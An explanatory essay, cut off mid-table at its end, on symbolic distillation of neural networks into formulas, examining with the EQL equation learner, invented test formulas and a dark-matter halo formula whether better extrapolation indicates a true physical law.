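# Does better extrapolation show that a formula distilled from a neural network is a true law?

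## How a formula is extracted from a network and tested outside its data

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short formula. A neural network is a function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training until the outputs match a set of examples. Distillation then searches for a formula that gives nearly the same outputs as the trained network. Physicists and astronomers have used this method since at least 2019, and in several well-known studies the formula predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did. Some of them take this as a sign that the formula has captured a real law. Others attribute the better predictions to the search's built-in preference for short formulas, or to the functions it could use.

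Formulas are appealing because a person can read them, check them against existing theory and try to explain them. *Symbolic Distillation of Neural Networks* (Cranmer, 2023) gives the example of Kepler's third law, a pattern in planetary data that Newton's theory of gravity later explained. It compares this law with the weights of a neural network, putting question marks where the explanation would go.

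### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression fixes the form of an equation in advance, say y = ax + b, and adjusts only the constants a and b. Symbolic regression also searches over forms, looking for a short formula that fits the data. The user supplies a function library, the operations and functions that the search may combine, such as +, ×, sin or exp. Eureqa, a program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson introduced in 2009, runs the search as a kind of artificial evolution. It combines pieces of formulas at random, keeps the results that do well and alters them again. Typical alterations swap one operator for another, add a term or replace part of the formula with a constant. Miles Cranmer's open-source package PySR works in much the same way. According to its documentation, symbolic regression works best on data with few input variables.

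If such a search minimised only error, it would produce ever longer formulas, since an extra term can nearly always fit a little more noise. The programs therefore also track complexity, a count of the operators, variables and constants in a formula, with weights that are chosen by the user and not determined by physics. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) counts a power, an exponential, a logarithm or an if-then condition as three points and everything else as one, so m₂Δx/r, with three variables and two operators, has a complexity of five. Eureqa then lists the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and a person has to choose one.

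The rule that Cranmer's group used for the choice looks for the point where accuracy jumps. Put the candidates in order of complexity c, and for each one compute

score = −Δ log(error) / Δc,

which is the fall in the logarithm of the error since the next simpler candidate, divided by the complexity added. The candidate with the highest score wins. Because of the logarithm, halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, applied the rule to Eureqa's candidates using squared error. The 2020 paper switched to mean absolute error (the average size of a miss), and early versions of PySR had the rule built in.

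A list of formulas from the 2020 paper gives an example. The data came from simulated bodies in a plane that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. Each formula describes a number that a network computed for a pair of bodies; m₂ is the mass of the pulling body, and Δx and Δy are the separations along the two axes. A force of size m₂/r along the line between the bodies has components m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r², so a correct formula is a linear combination of those two terms. The errors are from the paper, and the scores are calculated from them.

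| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The step from 14 to 16 cuts the error by a factor of five, and each later addition cuts it by about a tenth or less. The rule therefore selects the formula at 16, which has the correct form. But it is a rule of thumb and can stop too early. For a force that falls off as 1/r², the same arithmetic on the published errors gives a score of 0.44 to −142m₂Δy/r³ and 0.42 to a longer formula that contains both components. The rule therefore selects the one-component formula, although its error is almost nine times as large (160 against 18). Cranmer and colleagues defend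 the rule because it gave them the best recoveries in a variety of tests with known equations, where recovery means finding a formula algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data.

### From network to formula

Symbolic regression can run directly on data, but the search grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. Distilling a formula from a neural network breaks the problem into pieces small enough to search. When Cranmer and colleagues instead gave Eureqa the raw data for six bodies under a 1/r² force, with the features of every body as inputs, it converged on a meaningless expression that fitted poorly.

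The procedure begins with a network whose parts can be analyzed separately. In the simulations above, this was a graph network made up of two small networks. One, the message function, computes a message for each pair of connected bodies from those two bodies alone. The other takes a body and the sum of the messages it receives and computes the body's acceleration. Finding a formula for each function separately makes the search much smaller. If each function required a search through a billion candidate formulas, a joint search would have to cover a billion times a billion combinations, while two separate searches would cover two billion formulas.

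The network also has to keep its messages compact. A force in a plane has two components, but a standard graph network in this work had messages of 100 numbers, and it can spread the force across them in ways that no short formula describes. Cranmer and colleagues tried cutting the message to one number per spatial dimension. They also tried keeping all 100 numbers and penalizing their size during training, so that most of them shrink toward zero.

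A short argument shows why compact messages should be forces. It assumes that the network is exactly right for any number of bodies and, ignoring mass, that a function φ turns summed messages into a net force. A single sender with message e₁ then exerts a force f₁ = φ(e₁). Forces add, so two senders exert f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁ + e₂). It follows that φ(e₁) + φ(e₂) = φ(e₁ + e₂), which makes φ linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, φ can generally be inverted, and each message is then the true force after a linear transformation such as a rotation. The assumption of exactness is strong, since no trained network is exactly right for every number of bodies.

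The experiments still roughly matched the argument. Accuracy on data like the training data did not show which networks had learned a force that symbolic regression could find. On simulated springs in two dimensions, the standard network and the one with the penalty predicted new simulations about equally well, with errors of 0.047 and 0.045. Yet a linear combination of the true force components explained 3% of the variation in the standard network's messages and essentially all of it in the other's. Across four force laws in two and three dimensions, symbolic regression recovered the law in none of the eight cases from the standard network, in six from the network with the penalty, and in all eight from the network with cut-down messages.

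Once researchers have a suitable network, they run it over the training data and record the inputs and outputs of its message function. Cranmer and colleagues recorded the message component that varied most and passed 5,000 examples to the search. They also used their own knowledge of physics to make the search easier, replacing raw positions with separations and distances. The search then fits a formula to the recorded pairs. Researchers can repeat these steps for the other parts of the network, and they put the formulas into the model in place of the functions they approximate.

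The last step refits the formula's constants on the original data. This is needed because the formula approximates a network that itself approximates the data, so the two errors accumulate. Cranmer showed this in work on planetary orbits, where the masses that suited the network no longer suited the formula. The refitted formula gets its form by way of the network but its constants directly from the data, so any later comparison with the network is between two models fitted to the same examples.

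Standard software can now do much of this. SymTorch (2026) connects PySR to PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. It can wrap a single layer of a larger model and search for a formula that describes that layer.

### Kinds of test outside the data

Out-of-distribution prediction is prediction on data that differ systematically from the training data. Tests of it vary widely in difficulty. The simplest uses a wider input range, such as testing a model at 4 after fitting it to inputs between −1 and 1. This is extrapolation in the everyday sense, meaning prediction outside the training range (the region of inputs or outputs that the fitted data cover).

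Researchers can also hold out a range of outputs instead of inputs. They remove every example whose output exceeds some threshold, train on the rest and test on the removed examples, as Cranmer and colleagues did with the densest surroundings in a dark-matter simulation. Some of the removed examples may have ordinary inputs, so how far this test extrapolates depends on how closely extreme outputs correlate with extreme inputs.

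Researchers can also train a model on data from a system up to some date and test it on later data. The planetary work trained on data from 1980 to 2010 and validated on data from 2010 to 2013. The later data may still resemble the training data, because moons and inner planets repeat their orbits many times in thirty years. The test is harder when it uses a rollout, which is a long prediction made by feeding a model's one-step predictions back into it, because small errors then compound.

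Testing a formula on another simulator may change the relation between inputs and outputs, because two programs can model the same galaxies but represent processes too small to compute directly in different ways. A formula that was exactly right for the first program can then fail on the second even if it was extracted correctly. Testing on a new task keeps the same system but changes the question, for instance by using a network trained to predict a planet's next position to work out the force on it. This tests what the network has learned more than how widely a formula holds.

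A test can also change the size of the system. In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on systems of four or six bodies and tested them on other numbers of bodies. As bodies were added, error rose sharply in networks with wide messages but much less in networks whose messages had only two or three components. The comparison involved no formulas, so the whole gain came from the shape of the network. That shape is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

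### Cosine or polynomial

Suppose a quantity follows cos x and all the measurements lie between x = −1 and x = 1. Over that range the polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 differs from cos x by at most 0.0014. If each measurement has noise of about 0.01, seven times the largest difference, a few hundred measurements are too few to tell the two formulas apart. That would take several thousand, and more if the polynomial's constants were also fitted to the data. At x = 4, however, cos x is −0.65 and the polynomial is 3.67.

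If the function library includes cosine, a search with a simplicity prior (a built-in preference for formulas of low complexity) will choose cos x here, because it is by far the shorter expression. The library that Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa in 2020 had powers, exponentials and logarithms but no sine or cosine. On these data it could have produced only a substitute, probably a polynomial, and the prediction at x = 4 would have been far off. If the polynomial had been the true law instead, the measurements would have looked the same, and a search with cosine available would still have chosen cos x, which would have been wrong by more than 4 at x = 4.

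A measurement at x = 4 decides between these two candidates but doesn't rule out others. The same polynomial extended to the x¹² term stays within 0.003 of the cosine up to x = 4. At x = 8, it gives about 39, while the cosine is −0.15.

An ordinary neural network trained on the same points would extrapolate differently again, in a way that had little to do with cosines. Networks build their outputs by applying a simple activation function many times. A common choice, the ReLU, gives zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the network's output is made of straight pieces. Training doesn't determine where the pieces bend outside the data, and past the last bend the network extrapolates linearly. A ReLU network that fitted the cosine and its slope well up to x = 1, and had no bends further out, would continue along a straight line to about −2 at x = 4. With an activation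 function that levels off, such as tanh, the output would flatten out instead.

Here the network extrapolates badly, and the polynomial does worse. Formulas have no general advantage outside the data, and how well one extrapolates depends on which formula it is. The network is also a weak baseline. All the graph networks in the 2020 paper used ReLU, so a formula that extrapolates better than one of them has improved on something close to a straight line.

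### Three readings of a success

If a distilled formula predicts well outside its data and the network behind it does not, the reason may be that the formula is a true law, which also holds for the new cases. Cranmer and colleagues lean this way. After their dark-matter result, they recalled the physicist Eugene Wigner's essay on the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics and wrote that simple symbolic models are "remarkably effective in describing the universe".

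The simplicity prior may also explain the better extrapolation. A short formula has few constants that can fit chance features of the training data, so it may hold up better outside that data than a network with many weights, even when its form is wrong. A well-chosen function library is another possible explanation. Physicists who study forces include inverse powers in the library, and if the true law has roughly that shape, many combinations of the library's functions will extrapolate better than straight lines do.

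A distilled formula may extrapolate better than the network because it is a true law, because it is simple, or because the search library contains suitable functions. All three can hold at once, since a search finds a true law only if the library can express it and the law is short enough to reach. If the formula is a true law, searches with other data and other libraries should also find it, and it should keep holding as the tests move further outside the training data. If simplicity explains the extrapolation, rival short formulas of quite different form should extrapolate about as well. If the library explains it, changing the library should spoil the result, and building the same functions into the network should remove most of the network's disadvantage.

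## Pendulums and invented formulas: tests where the answer is known

When researchers generate data from a known formula, they can check whether a learned formula that predicts well outside its training range is also the right one. Much of this testing has used the equation learner (EQL), a neural network designed so that a person can read its trained weights as a formula (Martius and Lampert, 2016, *Extrapolation and learning equations*).

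### A network made of formula parts

Each layer of EQL contains a mixture of units, whereas an ordinary network applies the same activation function throughout. Some units pass their input on unchanged, some take its sine, cosine or sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends), and some multiply two inputs together. Each input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the results. Writing out the units and weights therefore gives an explicit formula.

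EQL involves no distillation, since the network is itself the formula. The "ordinary network" in the comparisons below is a separate model trained on the same data. The tests therefore don't show whether a formula distilled from a network improves on that network, but they show what a simplicity prior and a function library can achieve, and whether good extrapolation means that the formula is true.

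Martius and Lampert chose the functions with mechanics in mind. They left out division, square roots and logarithms, which are undefined for some inputs and can make training unstable.

A freshly trained EQL network with dozens of units would be a formula too long to read. To shorten it, training minimises

mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes weights toward zero, and a connection whose weight is zero drops out of the formula. The timing matters. If the penalty is on from the start, many weights get stuck at zero before they can change sign. If it stays on to the end, it shrinks the surviving weights and the predictions come out too small. Training therefore has three phases. The penalty is off for the first quarter of the run and on until 95% of the way through. It is then off again, and weights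 smaller than 0.001 stay fixed at zero while the others readjust. This last phase does the same job as refitting the constants of a distilled formula.

Repeating the training with different settings produces many candidate networks, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Martius and Lampert choose between them by Occam's razor, reasoning that the simplest formula is most likely the right one. Their example is the pair from the previous section, cos x and 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. They rank the candidates once by error on held-back data from the training range and once by number of active units, then pick the network with the smallest sum of squared ranks. The method therefore favors simplicity twice, through the penalty during training and through the count of units afterwards.

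### Results inside and outside the training range

The simplest test is a pendulum. Its state is an angle x₁ and an angular velocity x₂, and the network has to learn x₂/g and −sin x₁, where g is the gravitational constant. The training data were 1,000 points with both inputs between −2 and 2 and noise of 0.01. A near test set extended to 3 and a far one to 4, and both excluded the training region.

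Martius and Lampert also invented three formulas with four inputs:

- F-1: y = ⅓[sin(πx₁) + sin(2πx₂ + π/8) + x₂ − x₃x₄]
- F-2: y = ⅓[sin(πx₁) + x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²]
- F-3: y = ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

Here the training inputs ran from −1 to 1, the near test to 1.5 and the far test to 2. With four inputs, the far region has 15 times the volume of the training region. EQL cannot express the true equations of the last system in the table, a pendulum hanging from a cart on a rail. The ordinary network has tanh units, and Martius and Lampert tuned its size and penalty as they did for EQL. The errors are root mean squares, averaged over repeated runs from random starting weights.

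| Task | EQL, near | EQL, far | Ordinary network, near | Ordinary network, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| F-1 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| F-2 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| F-3 | 0.047 | 0.35 | 0.084 | 0.40 |
| F-3, no cosine in the library | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.40 |
| Cart-pendulum | 0.062 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 0.195 |

Inside the training range, every model in the table has an error of about 0.010 to 0.014, close to the noise. A user couldn't tell from these errors that some of the models go badly wrong outside that range.

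On the pendulum, EQL found 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁), which is correct apart from a small error in the constant. The training data cover more than half a period of the sine, so they constrain it well. The ordinary network fails because a network of tanh units tends to level off outside the data, while the true curve turns back, with −sin x₁ rising from −0.91 at x₁ = 2 to +0.76 at x₁ = 4. Results were similar for jointed robot arms, whose positions are sums of sines and cosines of the joint angles. When the joints swung twice as far as in training, EQL's errors were between 0.018 and 0.036, and the ordinary network's were between 0.35 and 0.42.

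These cases are favourable because the library contains exactly the functions that the true formula needs. The other rows of the table show three ways the result can differ.

### F-3: the right formula was available and simpler

EQL can express F-3, and the correct network would have had fewer active units than the one the rule selected, but training reached the correct network in only one run out of ten. In the others, it approximated (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) with an expression built from (x₁ + x₁x₂) cos(βx₁), where β is a fitted constant. This expression fits between −1 and 1 but fails quickly further out, because the factor x₁ makes the cosine's swings grow while the true sine's stay the same size.

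Removing cosine from the library fixed the problem in every run. The smaller library could still express the same functions, because a sine unit with a suitable constant added to its input is a cosine, so the removal changed only the path that training took. A rule that picks the simplest formula doesn't help if training never produces that formula, and a larger library can make this failure more likely. Martius and Lampert could spot the problem because they had written F-3 themselves.

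### F-2: a wrong formula that passed

F-2 contains the product x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4). Building it takes two hidden layers, one to compute the cosine and another to multiply it by x₂. The selected network had only one hidden layer and replaced the product with two sinusoids, but it still predicted well in the far range.

The imitation rests on an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(θ − kx) − cos(θ + kx) = 2 sin θ sin(kx).

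When kx is small, sin(kx) is close to kx, so the right-hand side is close to 2k · x sin θ. Dividing by 2k gives a stand-in for x sin θ that contains no multiplication:

[cos(θ − kx) − cos(θ + kx)] / 2k = sin θ · sin(kx)/k.

The cosine in F-2 is a sine with a shifted θ, so the same trick works there. Martius and Lampert report a value of 0.41 for k and a coefficient of 1.21 on one of the sinusoids, and the identity calls for 1/(2 × 0.41) = 1.22. (In the formula as they print it, both sinusoids depend on x₂ in the same way, which would merge them into one. This looks like a misprint, since the coefficients fit the identity so well.)

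The stand-in replaces x₂ with sin(0.41x₂)/0.41. At x₂ = 1, the edge of the training range, this is 2.8% too low. The factor of ⅓ in F-2 reduces the largest error in that range to 0.009, slightly less than the noise. The stand-in is 11% too low at x₂ = 2, where the far test ends, and 57% too low at x₂ = 5. It never exceeds 2.44, and it falls back to zero at about x₂ = 7.7, where the formula's cosine term would vanish.

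The imitation should miss the true formula by about 0.02 on average over the far test region. EQL's mean far error was 0.026 on F-2 and also 0.026 on F-1, where the network that Martius and Lampert inspected had the correct formula. The right and wrong formulas therefore scored the same on the test out to twice the training range. A test out to five times the range would have separated them easily.

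The selection rule favored the wrong formula here, because the imitation also fitted and has five active units, while the true formula needs at least six. The imitation is simpler only because of how the rule counts. It counts the extra units that a product requires, but it counts a sinusoid the same as a unit that copies its input. A person comparing the two expressions on paper would probably call the true formula, x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4), the simpler one.

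### The cart-pendulum: a missing function

The cart-pendulum equations divide by sin²x₂ + 1, where x₂ is the pendulum's angle, and EQL has no division. Near the training range, EQL's error was 0.062, more than three times the ordinary network's 0.018. In the far range both models failed, with errors of 0.180 for EQL and 0.195 for the network, although always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.96.

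This is the clearest case in the 2016 experiments of a formula that extrapolates worse than a network. EQL's formula was short enough to read, fitted the training data to within the noise, and came from the same procedure that had recovered the pendulum equations. The failure follows from the method's design. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, states that methods of this kind can recover only formulas that their chosen functions allow.

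Martius and Lampert also tested EQL on the measured energies of X-rays emitted by different elements, for which no exact short formula exists. The energy grows approximately as the square of the atomic number (Moseley's law). The usual selection rule, which counts units as well as error, returned only that square, so they selected by error alone. EQL then predicted the energies for the heaviest elements about as well as support vector regression, a standard method that adds up bumps centred on data points and gives no readable formula. The models were trained on elements up to atomic number 91 and tested only on 92 to 100, so the test required very little extrapolation.

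### Division, and forty points from outside

*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) introduces EQL÷, a successor to EQL that adds division units in the last layer. Division is difficult for a network that learns by small adjustments, because a/b and its slope grow without limit as b approaches zero. A division unit therefore returns zero when b is below a threshold and a/b when it is above, and a penalty pushes b upward. The threshold shrinks during training, so the unit gradually becomes ordinary division. It handles only positive denominators, which the paper justifies by arguing that measured quantities do not become infinite and the numerator can carry the sign.

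Training also uses some information from outside the range. Every 50 passes through the data, the program draws inputs from the whole region where the formula will be tested, without their correct outputs. It then penalises forbidden denominators and any output larger than 10, about three times the largest value expected in these experiments. This rules out formulas whose outputs become very large in the test region, but a formula can stay within the limit and still be wrong.

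The change to the selection rule matters more for the question of truth. Sahoo and colleagues found that the old ranking often picked the wrong network, partly because networks with practically equal errors received different ranks. They replaced the ranks with the error and the unit count, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. They then tried adding the error on 40 points with known correct outputs from outside the training range. These points were enough to pick the right formula from more than a hundred candidates, because right and wrong formulas differ so much outside that range.

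With those points available, Sahoo and colleagues searched over the weights given to the three criteria and got the best results by giving the unit count no weight. They guess that counting units is a poor measure of simplicity, since a network can reach the right function through a trigonometric identity that uses more terms but is easier to find. For instance, sin a · cos b equals ½[sin(a + b) + sin(a − b)]. Counting units may lead to rejecting a network that has found such an equivalent form, and it had already led to accepting the shorter but wrong form of F-2.

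The difference was largest on eight formulas that the program generated at random. With the 40 points, the typical far error was 0.04 or less on six of them, compared with only three when the program relied on error inside the range and the unit count. The ordinary network also had the 40 points but gained little, because none of its candidates was close to right. However, the random formulas came from EQL÷'s own architecture, so a correct answer was always available to it. Sahoo and colleagues also chose the weights for the selection rule on the same problems they report, which may make the rule look somewhat better than it is.

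EQL÷ solved F-3 in every run with both sine and cosine in its library, so removing cosine was not the only fix. On the cart-pendulum, its median error fell to 0.06, against 0.17 for the old EQL, 0.18 for the ordinary network and 0.19 for the evolutionary search program Eureqa. One run in ten went badly wrong, and the worst error was 4.20, more than four times the error from always predicting zero. A fourth invented formula, F-4, puts a sine inside a cosine. The researchers judged by inspection that about half the runs found its right form, but even the best run had an error of 0.07, seven times the noise.

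Sahoo and colleagues write that the original EQL had found the right answer for F-2, which conflicts with the 2016 account that it imitated the formula with two sinusoids. In their rerun, the original EQL had a median error of 0.03, compared with 0.01 for EQL÷. An error of 0.03 is close to what the two-sinusoid imitation would produce, and too high for an exact formula with well-fitted constants.

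EQL÷ was also tested on a control task. A cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, and its controller used the learned equations to simulate possible moves. In most trials, EQL÷ needed only two 20-second recordings of random motion, one for training and one for model selection. The pole was never near upright in the training data. A controller that used an ordinary network made the pole swing but never came close to balancing it.

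The forty outside points come from the region where the formula is then scored, so success there shows that the right formula was among the candidates and that a little data could identify it. The test no longer measures prediction in an unexplored region. The method also works only if someone can take measurements there, and scientists usually extrapolate because measurements are missing.

### What later equation learners changed

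Since 2018, researchers have tried to make the right formula easier to find, to allow more functions, and to choose between candidate formulas without data from outside the training range.

The result of training depends on the network's random starting weights. In *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an EQL network 20 times on each of ten simple functions. With a penalty on the square roots of the weights' sizes, which pushes small weights to zero more strongly than the original penalty does, all 20 runs recovered y = x, but only one recovered exp(−x²) and only one recovered (xy + z)/2. Penalizing the number of non-zero weights instead raised the count for (xy + z)/2 to 19 but lowered the count for x³ from six to one. Kim and colleagues argue that one success is enough, because after training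 between −1 and 1, the correct formula's error between −2 and 2 tends to be orders of magnitude lower than the others'. This again relies on data from outside the training range to select the formula.

They also connected EQL to an image-reading network and trained the pair to add two handwritten digits, using only pairs whose sum was below 15. On larger sums, the answers were right 87% of the time. When a ReLU network replaced EQL, it did equally well on small sums but was right only 0.8% of the time on larger ones. The image reader had seen every digit, so the ReLU network must have failed at the addition.

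Kubalík and Babuška (2025), in *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression*, attribute the unreliability to gradient training, which reduces the error through repeated small adjustments and tends to settle early on a poor structure. Their program evolves the network's structure by combining and altering candidates, much as Eureqa does with formulas, and uses gradient training only to tune the weights. They report that it finds good models more often than gradient training alone.

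In *Informed Equation Learning* (2021), Werner, Junginger and colleagues allowed division and logarithms in every layer of the network. The network reached the noise level on F-1, F-2 and F-3 in all five runs, although its function library was larger than the formulas needed. They selected the formulas using the 40 outside points.

EQL÷ still could not learn a formula whose denominator passes through zero inside the training range. In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) explain why, using the example of fitting 1/x with the model 1/(x + a), where training has to bring a to zero. Data points between 0 and −a push a in the opposite direction from points outside that interval, and the pushes largely cancel. Their remedy lets the weights be complex numbers during training, so that a can approach zero through complex values instead of only along the real line. On noise-free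 data from ten formulas, four of them with such denominators, their network had low errors inside and outside the training range, while EQL÷ failed on all four. PySR also did well on most of them. The complex version still has difficulty with sines and cosines over a wide range, because the pushes on a wave's frequency also cancel. Garmaev and colleagues treat low extrapolation error as a practical stand-in for recovery, an assumption that F-2 already calls into question.

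Werner and colleagues let an expert influence the choice between candidate formulas by setting a penalty for each function, for example penalizing a cosine five times as heavily as a sum. They tested this on data from y = 8cos(0.5x) − 4 with x between −1 and 1, where a parabola fits almost perfectly, so the choice of formula depended on the penalties. With equal penalties the program mostly chose a parabola, which is wrong, and when the cosine's penalty was lowered it chose the cosine.

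Their work on the power loss of an electric motor shows how much the selection rule can matter even when the search has succeeded. They ran PySR as a comparison, and under their own rule, which weighed error inside the range against complexity, one configuration had a median error of 230 watts. Under PySR's built-in rule, its error was 0.02 watts, as good as their own network.

Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023), in *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, object that EQL÷ depends on known points from outside the training range and on a guess at the largest output. In their method, the user instead states properties the formula must have, such as rising with a certain input or giving the same value when two inputs trade places. The program checks these properties on made-up inputs, which need no measured outputs. Among the least complex candidates, it picks the one that best combines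 low error with few violations. Kubalík and colleagues report that this does about as well as selection with outside data. The method can help only to the extent that the user knows something true about the system beyond the data.

Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, report a ranked series of formulas instead of a single one. Their version produces the series by starting with a large network, then repeatedly removing the connections that contribute least and retraining the rest. In tests on 31 known physics formulas, the top-ranked formula always explained more than 99% of the variation in held-back data, but it had the true structure in only 19 of the 31. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that PySR often recovers the structure of such simple formulas more reliably.

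For the remaining 12, they ask which terms the data support. They delete one term at a time and measure how much wider the error band around the predictions must be to cover 90% of the data. For β(1 + α cos θ), deleting either true term widened the band from 0.018 to 4.7 or more, while deleting the small spurious terms made it slightly narrower, so a reader could remove the spurious terms and get the right formula. The test helped less with μ(1 + χ)B, the energy of a magnet in a field. The network had found both true terms, μB and μχB, but with coefficients of 0.79 and 1.33 instead of 1, and extra terms made up the difference. Deleting μB widened the band about as much as deleting a spurious term did.

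## A formula for dark matter density tested on the densest regions

For the simulated forces, Cranmer and colleagues could compare each distilled formula with the law that had generated the data. They then tried the method on a problem with no known formula, predicting how much dark matter surrounds a point in a simulated universe. In the densest regions, the formula they found made better predictions than the network it came from.

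### Halos and overdensity

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Gravity pulls it into clumps called halos, which attract ordinary matter, and stars and galaxies form there. Cosmologists study halos in simulations that follow many dark matter particles from the early universe to the present.

Cranmer and colleagues used one of the thousands of simulations in the Quijote collection. According to *Predicting Interloper Fraction with Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a program finds Quijote's halos by linking particles that lie close together, and any linked group of more than 20 particles counts as a halo. The present-day catalogue for this simulation lists 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity.

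The quantity to predict is the overdensity,

δ = (ρ − ⟨ρ⟩) / ⟨ρ⟩,

where ρ is the density of matter around the halo's centre, smoothed over the surrounding region, and ⟨ρ⟩ is the average density. An overdensity of 0 is average, 1 is twice the average and −1 is empty space. The task is to predict a halo's δ from its own properties and those of nearby halos. Nothing moves in this problem, so any formula describes a pattern in a single snapshot.

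To build the graph, the researchers linked all halos within 50 distance units of each other, or about 150 million light years. This produced 30,437,218 one-way links, which is 141 for each halo. (The paper gives 71 neighbours per halo, which seems to count each pair only once.)

### The formula and its seven constants

As in the force experiments, the network's messages had 100 components and training used the penalty that shrinks them, but the layers were wider. After training, each message was in effect a single number, because one component had a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the other 99 had standard deviations below 10⁻⁸.

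Eureqa found one formula for the messages and another for the step from their sum to δ. Joined together, they give

e_i = sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + M_j) / (C₅ + (C₆ r_ij)^C₇)

δ_i ≈ C₁ + e_i / (C₂ + C₃ M_i)

where M_i is the mass of the halo in question, M_j is the mass of a neighbour and r_ij is the distance between them. Cranmer and colleagues then fitted the seven constants to the data. The last column of the table comes from the extrapolation test described below.

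| Constant | What it does | Fitted to all halos | Fitted to halos with δ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Gives the prediction for a halo with no neighbours | −0.156 | −0.149 |
| C₂ | Scales the neighbours' total effect | 3.80 | 3.77 |
| C₃ | Reduces that effect for heavier halos | 0.0809 | 0.0789 |
| C₄ | Adds a fixed amount for each neighbour, whatever its mass | 0.438 | 0.442 |
| C₅ | Sets the weight of close neighbours | 7.06 | 7.09 |
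| C₆ | Helps set the distance at which neighbours stop counting | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| C₇ | Sets how sharply they stop counting | 20.3 | 21.3 |

Only six of the constants are independent. Doubling both terms of the denominator in e_i halves the sum, and halving C₂ and C₃ cancels the change. Quite different sets of values therefore give the same formula, so a physicist could not interpret C₂ or C₅ on its own.

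The paper compares the distilled formula with one that a scientist might write by hand. The hand-designed formula adds up the mass of all neighbours within 20 units, multiplies the total by a factor that rises with the halo's own mass, and adds a constant. Its average error over the halos was 0.121, against 0.0882 for the distilled formula and 0.421 for predicting the same δ everywhere. Cranmer and colleagues call it quite surprising that their formula fits better than one "hand-designed by scientists". Its error is 27% lower, but the hand-designed formula has only three constants, and the paper presents it as an example of what one might try, not as the best formula in use.

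The two formulas also disagree about the effect of a halo's own mass. Heavy halos tend to sit in dense surroundings, a well-known pattern that the paper says its formula captures. Yet if two halos have identical neighbours, the distilled formula gives the heavier one a lower δ, while the hand-designed formula gives it a higher one. Both effects are roughly 2% per unit of mass. The distilled formula's result is odder, since a halo's own mass is part of the matter around its centre. The mass term in each formula may correct errors left by the other terms, in which case neither sign has a direct physical meaning. The paper leaves the less obvious features of its formula to a future astrophysics study.

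### A sphere around each halo

The exponent of 20 makes the distance term behave almost like a switch. Neighbours count almost fully until they near a cutoff distance, where (C₆r)^C₇ equals C₅, and hardly at all beyond it. A neighbour has 99% of its full weight at 80% of the cutoff distance, half at the cutoff, and about 2% at 120%. The formula therefore does nearly the same thing as the hand-designed one, which adds up the mass inside a sphere.

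The constants put the cutoff at 0.071. This can't be in the paper's distance units, in which linked halos are up to 50 apart. The paper does not give the conversion, but a plausible guess is that the researchers divided positions by their standard deviation, a routine step before training a network. Quijote's simulated box is 1,000 units on a side, and positions spread evenly along a side have a standard deviation of 289. The cutoff would then be 20.5 units, close to the 20 units that Cranmer and colleagues give as their smoothing radius.

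If that is right, the distilled formula largely reproduces how the researchers computed δ. A density smoothed over a sphere is the mass in the sphere divided by its volume, under any law of gravity. The formula estimates that mass from the halos in the catalogue. The empirical part of the formula is the relation between these halos and the rest of the matter, including clumps too small for the catalogue. The fixed amount C₄ for each neighbour may represent some of this missing matter.

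A second formula in the paper supports this reading. Cranmer and colleagues repeated the procedure without the masses, because halo velocities can be observed more directly. The new formula has the same distance term but uses a neighbour's speed relative to the halo instead of its mass. They explain that heavier objects accelerate the matter around them to higher speeds. All seven constants are different, with an exponent of 13 instead of 20, but they also give a cutoff of 0.071. The formula's error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed formula's.

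The two distilled formulas behave differently in very dense regions. In the formula that uses masses, δ rises in proportion to the neighbours' total e_i, however large that total becomes. In the one that uses velocities, the total also appears in the denominator, multiplied by the halo's speed, so the predicted δ levels off for any moving halo. Both formulas came from the same halos by the same method, but at most one can be right for arbitrarily dense surroundings.

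### Hiding the densest halos

For the extrapolation test, Cranmer and colleagues hid the 20% of halos with δ above 1. They trained a new network on the rest and distilled it into a formula of the same form as before. They fitted the formula's constants to the visible halos and compared it with the new network. The table gives average absolute errors in δ.

| Model | Visible halos (δ ≤ 1) | Hidden halos (δ > 1) |
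|---|---|---|
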